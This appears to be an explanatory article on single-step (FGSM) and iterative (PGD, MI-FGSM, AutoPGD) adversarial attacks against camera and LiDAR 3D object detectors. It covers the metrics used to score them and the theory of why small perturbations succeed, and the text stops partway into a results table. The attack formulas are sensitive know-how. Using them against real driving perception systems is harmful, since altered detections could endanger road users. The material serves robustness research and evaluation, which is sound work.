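# Single-step (FGSM) and iterative adversarial attacks on 3D object detectors

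## What a 3D object detector does and how an attack on it is scored

A 3D object detector is a model that takes readings from a vehicle's sensors and outputs a 3D box for each object it finds. Each box has a class (such as car, pedestrian or traffic cone), a position, a size, a heading and a confidence score. Driving software uses the boxes to predict where other road users will go and to plan a path around them, so a missing box or one in the wrong lane can affect how the car steers and brakes.

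An adversarial attack tests a 3D object detector by making small changes to its input, calculated to make the output wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the change in one step. Iterative attacks, of which projected gradient descent (PGD) is the best known, take several smaller steps under the same limit on the total change and recompute the direction after each one. Researchers have run both kinds against the same detectors, and the difference between the results helps show how far to trust a one-step test, which takes less computation. Sensors, detector designs and scoring rules vary from study to study, so interpreting the results takes some knowledge of all three.

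### Sensors and datasets

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with human-drawn boxes at two frames per second. The recording cars carried six cameras covering the full circle, one spinning LiDAR and five radars. A camera-only detector receives six colour images of 1600 × 900 pixels for each moment. These images are detailed but don't measure distance directly. A LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and outputs a point cloud, a list of points with three coordinates each. The nuScenes LiDAR is accurate to about 2 cm, but its clouds are sparse, so a distant bicycle may return only a few points.

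The nuScenes dataset is still in regular use. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and Nguyen, 2026) uses it for attacks on detectors that combine cameras with radar. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attacks seven camera and LiDAR detectors on the nuScenes validation set, which holds 150 scenes and 6,019 labelled frames. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) covers more camera detectors but runs its attacks on a small subset, nuScenes-mini, to save computation.

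LiDAR research often uses two other datasets, KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) attacked eight detectors on both in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*. KITTI comes from a single LiDAR with 64 scan lines and has labels only for objects in the front camera's view. Waymo's cars carried five LiDARs. An average frame has 177,000 points in Waymo, 120,000 in KITTI and 34,000 in nuScenes, according to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019).

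### Families of detectors

The main difficulty for a camera detector is depth, because a small car nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. Camera detectors differ mostly in how they deal with this ambiguity.

FCOS3D and PGD-Det work on one image at a time. FCOS3D extends an ordinary 2D detector to predict 3D boxes directly from the image. PGD-Det (short for "Probabilistic and Geometric Depth", unrelated to the PGD attack) adds a model of uncertainty and a graph that passes depth information between objects in the same image.

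BEVDet and BEVDepth build a bird's-eye view (BEV), an internal map of the scene from above. They estimate a depth for every pixel, place the image features at the corresponding positions in space and predict boxes from the resulting map. Unlike BEVDet, BEVDepth uses LiDAR points as the correct depths during training, but both need only cameras once trained.

DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer do not estimate depth separately. They use a set of learned vectors, called queries, to gather information from the images. DETR3D projects 3D positions into the images and reads the features there, while PETR attaches 3D position information to the image features. BEVFormer uses its queries to fill in a BEV map and also draws on the maps from earlier frames. Zhu and colleagues class DETR3D as a detector without BEV, but Xie and colleagues class it as one with BEV, so their general statements about BEV detectors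 cover different sets of models.

LiDAR detectors differ in how they organise the points. SECOND and Voxel-RCNN group them into voxels, small cells of a 3D grid, and typically start from the average of the points in each cell. PointPillar uses vertical columns instead of cells and encodes how far each point lies from the middle of its column. PointRCNN and 3DSSD work on the raw points, and PV-RCNN combines points with voxels.

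TransFusion and BEVFusion use both camera images and LiDAR point clouds. TransFusion makes its initial object proposals from the point cloud alone, then adds the images. BEVFusion merges the two sources on a BEV map before making any proposals, so a perturbation in the images can affect detection at an earlier stage.

### What the attacker may change

Training a detector means lowering a loss, a number that grows as the predicted classes and boxes move further from the true ones. Anyone with full access to the model can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every pixel value or point coordinate, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how fast. An attack that uses this access is a white-box attack. A transfer attack computes the change on one model and applies it to another.

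An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output. In the untargeted form, where any wrong output will do, the attacker tries to solve

maximise L(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the clean input, x′ the altered one, f the detector, y the true boxes and L the loss. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring size that the double bars stand for.

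Image attacks normally use the l∞ norm, which limits each value separately. For example, if a pixel's red, green and blue values are 120, 64 and 200 on the scale from 0 to 255, an attacker with ε = 8 may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. Six full-size nuScenes images contain about 26 million such values, and the attacker can change all of them at once, each by up to 8, or about 3 per cent of the scale. Zhu and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 8, and Xie and colleagues fixed theirs at 5.

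For LiDAR, Zhang and colleagues limit the straight-line distance that each point may travel, which is the l2 norm of its shift:

√(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²) ≤ ε.

With ε = 10 cm, a point may move 10 cm along one axis, or about 5.8 cm along each of the three axes at once. An l∞ limit of 10 cm would be looser because it allows 10 cm along every axis at once, for a total shift of about 17 cm. Zhang and colleagues used budgets from 0.5 to 10 cm and stopped there because larger shifts pull the cloud too far from its original shape. They also tested attacks that delete or add points, but the comparison between single-step and iterative attacks concerns shifted points.

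Pixel levels and centimetres have no common scale, so ε = 5 in a camera study can't be compared with ε = 5 in a LiDAR study. Xie and colleagues also concede that changing individual pixels is hard in real driving, because the attacker would have to alter the camera images in real time. They defend the test because some attackers may know the model fully and have access to the running system, and because the results give insight into how robust the detectors are.

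### Average precision

A detector may output dozens of boxes for one frame, some correct, some misplaced and some on empty road. Average precision (AP) summarizes these boxes as one number between 0 and 1, which many papers multiply by 100.

The scorer first decides which predicted boxes count as correct. KITTI and Waymo use overlap, which is the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total volume they cover. The usual threshold in both datasets is 0.7 for cars (Waymo's class is "vehicles") and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. nuScenes uses the distance between the two centres on the ground, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Caesar and colleagues chose distance because a small position error can leave a thin object such as a pedestrian with no overlap, which makes camera detectors hard to compare.

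The choice of matching rule affects the score. Suppose a predicted box has the right size and heading but sits 0.9 m too far forward on a car 4 m long. The predicted and true boxes share 3.1 m of a combined 4.9 m, an overlap of 0.63, so the KITTI rule counts the prediction as wrong. In nuScenes, it fails at the 0.5 m threshold but passes at the other three. Raw scores from the two datasets therefore cannot be compared directly.

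Next the scorer ranks the boxes by confidence and goes down the list. After each box it computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. Suppose a scene has four cars and the detector outputs five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 until recall reaches one half, and 0.75 when recall reaches three quarters. The detector misses the fourth car. A common convention uses, at each recall level, the highest precision at that level or any higher one. The area is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

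An attack can lower AP in two ways. If it creates one false box with the highest confidence, AP falls to about 0.48, although the detector still finds the same three cars. If it removes the most confident correct box, AP falls to about 0.42. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which the attacked detector produces more false boxes and no longer finds some real objects.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, and in nuScenes also over the four distances, which makes 40 values for its ten classes. Caesar and colleagues also discard the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10 per cent, and a class with nothing left scores zero. This matters for strong attacks, because a detector that still finds one pedestrian in twenty scores zero for pedestrians.

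### The nuScenes detection score

mAP registers whether a box is close enough and ignores how good it is otherwise. Caesar and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), from mAP and five errors:

NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10.

The sum covers errors in position (metres), size (one minus the overlap after the scorer has aligned the two boxes), heading (radians), speed (metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing (one minus the accuracy). Any error above 1 counts as 1, so it adds nothing to the score, and a larger error doesn't lower the score further. Half the weight in NDS goes to mAP and half to these five measures of box quality.

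An example from Xie and colleagues shows the arithmetic. Under a single-step attack, DETR3D had an mAP of 0.1406:

| Component | Measured value | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.1406 | 5 × 0.1406 = 0.7030 |
| Position error | 0.9066 | 0.0934 |
| Size error | 0.4804 | 0.5196 |
| Heading error | 0.7946 | 0.2054 |
| Speed error | 0.9122 | 0.0878 |
| Attribute error | 0.3498 | 0.6502 |
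| Total | | 2.2594 |

Dividing the total by ten gives an NDS of 0.2259, well above the mAP. The five error terms account for more than two thirds of the score, and most of that comes from size and attributes. Under the same attack, BEVDet's errors in position, heading and speed were all above 1, so they added nothing to its score. Its NDS of 0.143 came from mAP, size and attributes.

NDS can stay well above mAP after an attack because the scorer computes the errors in NDS only from boxes within 2 m of a real object of the same class. Missed objects and false boxes lower mAP, but the errors cover only the objects still detected, which may be the easy ones that are large and close to the car. The rules set all of a class's errors to 1 only when its recall fails to reach 10 per cent. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, a ten-step attack left DETR3D with an mAP of 1.8 out of 100 and an NDS of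 15.9, of which mAP contributed 0.9 points. The NDS alone makes this detector look much less damaged than it was, so mAP is the better measure of the damage an attack does to detection itself.

### Comparing detectors that start from different levels

Zhu and colleagues measured the following scores on clean data, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Detector | Sensors | Design | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
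| FCOS3D | Cameras | Single image | 29.8 | 37.7 |
| BEVDet | Cameras | BEV with depth estimation | 29.2 | 37.2 |
| BEVDepth | Cameras | BEV with depth estimation | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| DETR3D | Cameras | Queries | 34.7 | 42.2 |
| BEVFormer | Cameras | Queries that fill a BEV map | 37.0 | 47.9 |
| TransFusion | Cameras and LiDAR | Proposals from LiDAR | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and LiDAR | Merged BEV map | 68.5 | 71.4 |

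A loss in mAP points is hard to interpret because detectors' clean scores differ so much. Ten points is a third of FCOS3D's clean mAP but about a seventh of BEVFusion's. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the mAP ratio, which is mAP under attack divided by mAP on clean data, expressed as a percentage. In their strongest test on KITTI, a PGD attack with a 10 cm budget, PointPillar's mAP fell from 67.22 to 4.89, a ratio of about 7 per cent. Some papers instead report the relative drop, which is 100 per cent minus the ratio, or about 93 per cent here.

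The ratio is meaningful only if both scores come from the same frames. Xie and colleagues measured clean performance on the full validation set but performance under attack on nuScenes-mini, so dividing one by the other would mix the effect of the attack with the difference between the two sets of scenes. Their scores under attack can still be compared with one another.

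## Theory: how the fast gradient sign method works in one step

In December 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, three researchers at Google, published the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, along with an explanation of why it works. Later researchers have kept the method but disputed that explanation. Their original attacks targeted image classifiers, which assign a single class to a whole picture. The method also works on 3D object detectors because it needs only a loss and the gradient of that loss with respect to the input.

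### What researchers believed in 2014

Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported adversarial examples a year earlier. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation procedure, to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign it a chosen wrong class. The search was slow and did not explain why adversarial examples exist.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to every ordinary image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a rule that should separate positive from negative numbers but misclassifies every rational one. A random real number is almost certainly irrational, so the rule classifies it correctly, but every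 number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Researchers suspected that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks created such pockets of error, perhaps helped by too little regularisation (measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely).

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Softmax regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, also has adversarial examples, so deep non-linearity can't be necessary. An image that fools one network often fools another with a different design or different training data, which would be unlikely if the errors occurred only in tiny, irregular pockets of the input space. Engineers also choose nearly linear parts because they make networks easier to train. For example, a ReLU, the most common unit, passes positive inputs through unchanged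 and outputs zero otherwise.

### Deriving the step

Write L(x) for the loss at the input x, g for its gradient there, and η for the change that the attacker adds. For a small change, the loss is approximately

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ,

where n is the number of input values. This is the first-order approximation: it treats the loss as a flat slope with the steepness it has at x. The attacker cannot alter L(x), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while no ηᵢ exceeds ε in either direction.

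An l∞ limit gives each value its own allowance, so the attacker can solve for each one separately. The product gᵢηᵢ can't be larger than ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that maximum when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. Doing this for every value gives FGSM:

x′ = x + ε sign(g).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the l1 norm of g. A pixel with a weak gradient moves as far as one with a strong gradient, because ε limits each pixel separately and moving one less would not let another move more. The attacker computes g with one forward and one backward pass through the model, as in a training step, and usually clips the perturbed image to the valid range of pixel values.

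Under an l2 limit the values share one allowance, and a change to one leaves less for the others. For a fixed length of η, the sum is largest when η points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore

x′ = x + ε g/‖g‖₂,

with a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂. This is the fast gradient method (FGM), which spends most of the budget where the gradient is strongest. In the LiDAR tests by Zhang and colleagues the limit applies to each point, so the three coordinates of a point share an allowance but different points do not. The same reasoning then moves every point by the full ε along its own three-number gradient.

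Papers do not always use the names consistently. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2018) gives FGSM as x + εg, without taking the sign of the gradient g or dividing it by its length. The size of the change then depends on the size of the gradient, and ε no longer limits it.

For example, if the input is (120, 64, 200, 90), the gradient of the loss is (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1) and ε is 2 pixel levels, FGSM changes the input to (122, 62, 202, 88). The predicted rise in the loss is 2 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 2.4. The table compares this step with three others for the same input.

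| Step | Changes | Largest change | l2 length | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step (FGSM) | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Gradient, scaled to a largest change of 2 | +2, −1, +0.67, −0.33 | 2 | 2.36 | 1.67 |
| Gradient, scaled to length 4 (FGM) | +3.39, −1.70, +1.13, −0.57 | 3.39 | 4 | 2.83 |
| One random choice of signs | +2, +2, −2, +2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The sign step does better than the scaled gradient when each value can change by at most 2, because the scaled gradient changes three of the four values by less than that. FGM does better when the total length is limited to 4, but it changes the first value by more than the l∞ limit permits. Each step is the best one under its own limit, provided that the loss has a constant slope over the distance.

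FGSM is exactly optimal for logistic regression, which chooses between two classes from a weighted sum of the inputs. The loss is curved, but it depends on the input only through the weighted sum and always rises as that sum moves towards the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on clean digits and 99 per cent after a sign step.

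### Why many small changes add up

The linear explanation relies on the number of input values. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by its weight and adds the results to get a score, w · x. Adding ε sign(w) to the input raises the score by ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmn if m is the average absolute weight. Each value changes by at most ε, but the increase in the score grows with n. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

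Random noise of the same strength has far less effect. If the attacker adds +ε or −ε to each value at random with equal probability, some terms raise the score and others lower it. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect (the root mean square) is ε‖w‖₂. The sign step therefore changes the score ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as much as noise typically does.

For the six nuScenes images, n is 25.92 million. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 standard deviations. Measured in standard deviations, ‖w‖₁ is then about 0.8n and ‖w‖₂ is about √n, so their ratio is about 0.8√n, or 4,000. In such a model, a sign step moves the score about 4,000 times as far as typical noise does, even though it changes no single value by more than the noise does.

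A real detector's ratio may be much lower. It can range from 1, when only one value has a nonzero gradient, to √n (about 5,100 here), when all gradients have the same magnitude. If the gradient were Gaussian over 1 per cent of the values, such as those near the objects, and zero elsewhere, the ratio would be about 400.

Under the formula εmn, doubling n doubles the damage only if the average weight stays the same. Engineers normally start training with smaller weights when a layer has more inputs, to keep its output at a similar size. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the l1 norm of the input gradient grows with the square root of n in many standard designs. Quadrupling the number of pixels in an image would then only double the predicted rise.

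### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method mostly on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Their main model was a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
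| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The maxout network misclassified nine images in ten, with almost total confidence in its wrong answers. Combining twelve networks barely helped, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual models. The RBF network is far from linear because it responds only to inputs near a stored centre. It also made many mistakes, but its confidence in them was close to zero, compared with an average of 60.6 per cent on clean digits. The researchers saw this as support for their explanation, though they could not train deeper RBF networks to fit the data well.

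These budgets are large for detector studies. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, so 0.25 corresponds to about 64 levels out of 255, whereas Zhu and colleagues stopped at 8. People can still read the digits because the images are almost pure black and white. In the paper's best-known example, FGSM used a much smaller ε of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and changed the class that GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, gave to an ImageNet photograph. This example covers only one picture and doesn't provide an error rate.

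A control experiment supported the comparison with random noise. The researchers trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of the same strength added. FGSM still produced error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4 per cent when the training images had no added noise. Training on random noise therefore gave the networks almost no protection against changes in the direction FGSM uses.

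The team also followed one digit along the sign direction and recorded the network's scores for all ten classes as ε increased. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets as fine as the rational numbers. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest class boundary around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, in up to 50 perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which also suggests that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions.

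### Does dimension explain the damage?

Tanay and Griffin accept that FGSM works but find the argument from dimension unconvincing, because the clean score w · x is also a sum of n terms. If that score also grows in proportion to n, the attack's share of the total stays the same however large the image becomes.

They tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by about 50. They trained a linear classifier at each size, and both had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. To make the classifiers mislabel 99 per cent of the digits, they needed a change with an l2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions had not made the classifier easier to fool.

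A second test used 100 × 100 images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either black or white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and give equal weight to every pixel in the right half. Moving an image along the gradient turned the black half grey and then white, which made it a real member of the other class. This model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet it has no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin therefore propose that the cause is the position of the boundary between classes. Training can tilt the boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary, which brings it very close to the data with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

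The disagreement is about how fast the clean score grows with n. The weights of the digit classifiers resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, so on a clean digit most terms of w · x have the same sign and the score grows in proportion to n. If the weights have no such relation to the image, the terms partly cancel and the clean score grows only in proportion to √n, while the effect of the sign step still grows in proportion to n. The dimension argument then holds, because the attack's effect grows relative to the clean score as images get larger.

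### Proofs for networks with random weights

Networks with random weights have no relation to the image, and for them several groups have proved that one step is enough. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks that decide between two classes by the sign of their output. They scale the input, with d values, to a length of √d. With high probability three things then hold:

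- The output is of order 1, whatever the value of d.
- The length of the gradient is also of order 1.
- The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d.

A step of constant length along or against the gradient, whichever moves the output toward zero, is therefore enough to flip the output's sign. The step is only about 1/√d times as long as the input.

One lemma in the proof quantifies how linear the network has to be. If the gradient changes by at most 10 per cent of its length anywhere within reach of the step, the actual change in output is within 10 per cent of the predicted change. In experiments with one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and units, a single step flipped the output for all 10,000 samples. Networks with up to six hidden layers gave the same result once they were large enough.

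The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues applies only to networks of limited width, meaning the number of units in the hidden layer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and covered networks with more layers. Their proof also requires less linearity, because the network must be nearly linear only along the gradient. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the one-step result to convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images. Their proof assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth units, which excludes the ordinary ReLU.

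For six nuScenes images, 1/√d is about 0.02 per cent. Changing every pixel by 5 levels is a change of about 4 per cent for a typical pixel value of 128, which is about 200 times as much. The comparison is rough because the proofs do not specify constant factors, but it suggests that if a detector behaved like a random network, the budgets in the camera studies would be far larger than one step needs.

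These proofs assume no relation between a network's weights and its input images, but training a detector is meant to create one. The proofs also concern a step along the gradient itself, as in FGM, and measure its length in the l2 norm. Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation, but they cover only untrained networks.

### Measuring linearity in trained networks

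A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output is an exactly linear function of the input within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every region a straight line passes through, so they could check the linear explanation without sampling.

They drew one line from each test image to its FGSM version, which the network classified differently, and another in a random direction, then counted the regions each line crossed per unit of distance. The lines crossed many regions, whereas under the strict form of the linear explanation the image and its FGSM version would lie in the same one. The FGSM lines usually crossed more regions than the random ones. In one comparison of normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random counts was 1.36, and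 the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76. Paiton and colleagues found a similar pattern in the boundaries between classes, which curve more in adversarial directions than in random ones.

The linear explanation would still largely hold across many regions if the gradient were nearly the same in all of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge this, and also compared the gradient at the image with the gradient in each region along the line. The average error was more than 250 per cent. The lemma of Bubeck and colleagues gives no guarantee when the error is that large, because the output could move in the wrong direction.

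These measurements refute the claim that an image and its adversarial version share a linear region, and they make it unlikely that the gradient is even roughly constant between them. Goodfellow and colleagues made a somewhat weaker claim. They described their curves as piecewise linear and wrote that a change need only have a positive dot product with the gradient and be large enough.

FGSM had still changed the network's answer for every image that Sotoudeh and Thakur used in their test. The change in loss depends only on the slope in the direction of the step, added up along the way, so the gradient can change a great deal in other directions without affecting that total. Suppose the gradient keeps its original value and gains a new component, two and a half times as long, at right angles to the step. The error is then 250 per cent, but the loss still rises exactly as predicted. Even if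 the slope varies along the step, the loss ends up higher as long as the increases outweigh the decreases. One step can therefore raise the loss substantially even in a network that is not close to linear.

Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause, according to Gorton and Lewis (2025). In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, they propose that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have separate directions for, so the features interfere with one another. Their evidence comes from toy models and one image classifier, ResNet18.

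*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that the linear explanation does not readily account for the greater success of iterative attacks. If the loss were linear throughout the perturbation budget, the single sign step would already be the best possible change, and recomputing the gradient along the way would not improve the attack.

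## Theory: what repeated steps add

An iterative attack's advantage over FGSM depends on the curvature of the loss and the size of the perturbation budget.

### When one step is enough

A second-order approximation adds the curvature that the derivation of FGSM leaves out:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g · η + ½ ηᵀHη.

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the change in each entry of the gradient g as each input value changes. For a sign step of size ε, the rise in the loss then has the form

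aε − bε²,

where a is the l1 norm of the gradient and b measures how strongly the loss bends downward along the step. If b is zero or negative, the step gains at least as much as the linear estimate predicts. If b is positive, curvature removes a fraction bε/a of the predicted rise, so a budget ten times smaller loses a fraction ten times smaller. The rise is largest at ε = a/2b and falls back to zero at ε = a/b. Any longer step lowers the loss.

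The simplest example has one input value and a = b = 1, so the loss changes by d − d². The attacker starts at d = 0 and may move d by up to ε in either direction. The table compares one full step with four steps of a quarter the size.

| Budget ε | One step ends at | Gain | Four steps end at | Gain | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
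| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

At ε = 0.1 the slope hardly changes, and one step achieves the best possible gain. At ε = 1 the slope at the start points towards larger d, so the single step passes over the peak and lands at d = 1, where the loss is the same as at the start. The four smaller steps reach the peak at 0.5 after two moves and stay there because the slope is zero. At ε = 1.5 the smaller steps also overshoot the peak and jump back and forth between 0.375 and 0.75.

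With many input values, an iterative attack can also change direction. Suppose it takes T sign steps of size ε/T. If no entry of the gradient changes sign along the way, each value moves in one direction throughout and the attack ends at exactly the image that FGSM produces, even if the gradient grows or shrinks severalfold. Because only sign changes matter, we cannot infer how much an iterative attack would gain from the large gradient changes that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured.

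Single-step and iterative attacks should therefore do nearly equal damage at small budgets. At larger budgets, the iterative attack should do more damage, and the single-step attack may even get weaker as its budget grows.

### From the basic iterative method to AutoPGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method, which later papers also call I-FGSM. It repeats the sign step with a smaller step size α and a fresh gradient each time:

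xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α sign(∇L(xₜ))).

The clipping keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one pixel level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8 this gives ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to move by the full ε.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treated this procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard method for constrained optimisation. The attack raises the loss by descending on its negative. After each step, it projects the input to the nearest point in the allowed region. Under an l∞ limit, this is the same as clipping each value. Under the l2 limit that Zhang and colleagues set for each LiDAR point, projection shortens the point's shift without changing its direction. For example, if a step leaves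 a point 9 cm forward and 12 cm to the left of where it began, the shift is 15 cm long. With a 10 cm limit, projection shortens it to 6 cm forward and 8 cm left.

Mądry and colleagues also started the attack from a random point in the allowed region. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks for PyTorch, does this by first adding a uniformly random change between −ε and ε to each input value. The attacker can run PGD from several random starts and keep the most damaging result, which lowers the chance of missing a better one elsewhere in the region.

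Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed the direction of each step. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇L(xₜ)/‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(mₜ₊₁).

Dividing by the l1 norm prevents one large gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep. Setting μ = 0 gives I-FGSM, and the researchers used μ = 1, which adds up all the scaled gradients so far. If a pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are +3, −1 and +2, I-FGSM moves it up, down and up, while MI-FGSM with μ = 1 moves it up all three times because the running totals are 3, 2 and 4. The l2 version, MI-FGM, uses the running total divided by its l2 norm instead of the sign of the total.

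All these attacks need a step size, and a poor choice can weaken them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoPGD, which adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and combines 75 per cent of each new step with 25 per cent of the previous move. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if it left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

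After each halving, AutoPGD resumes from the best point found so far. In the last row of the earlier table, this rule would move the attack back from 0.75 to 0.375 and let it approach the peak with shorter steps. A 100-step run has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so it explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later.

Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers trained to resist attacks. With the usual cross-entropy loss, AutoPGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 of the classifiers. The difference was small, with average accuracy at 54.00 per cent under AutoPGD and 54.84 per cent under the strongest single version of PGD. AutoPGD's main advantage is that researchers don't have to find a good step size for each model.

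### Searching for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set no budget in advance. Their attack searches for the smallest change δ that makes a classifier output a chosen wrong class t, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ).

Here f is the margin by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the logit of class t, where logits are the scores before the classifier converts them to probabilities. Once class t is ahead, f stops falling (unless the attacker asks for extra confidence), and the attack can then reduce δ. The constant c balances these two aims. If c is too small, the attack rarely changes the class, and if it is too large, δ is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works.

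In their l2 attack, they also use the hyperbolic tangent to write each pixel as a function of an unrestricted variable, which keeps the pixel between black and white. This removes the need for clipping, which can interfere with optimisers that use momentum.

These attacks give a distance for each image, whereas a PGD test gives the accuracy that remains at a fixed budget. Dong and colleagues left them out of their comparison for this reason. Detectors are harder to test this way because one frame contains many objects, and the researcher must first decide how many the attack has to spoil to count as a success.

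Mądry and colleagues maximised a Carlini-Wagner loss with PGD under a fixed budget. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, 30 steps with this loss left accuracy at 46.8 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

### Early results on image classifiers

Dong and colleagues attacked four ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 16 pixel levels, using 1,000 images that all four classified correctly. The iterative attacks took ten steps. The table gives the percentage of images that each attack caused the model to misclassify.

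| Classifier | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
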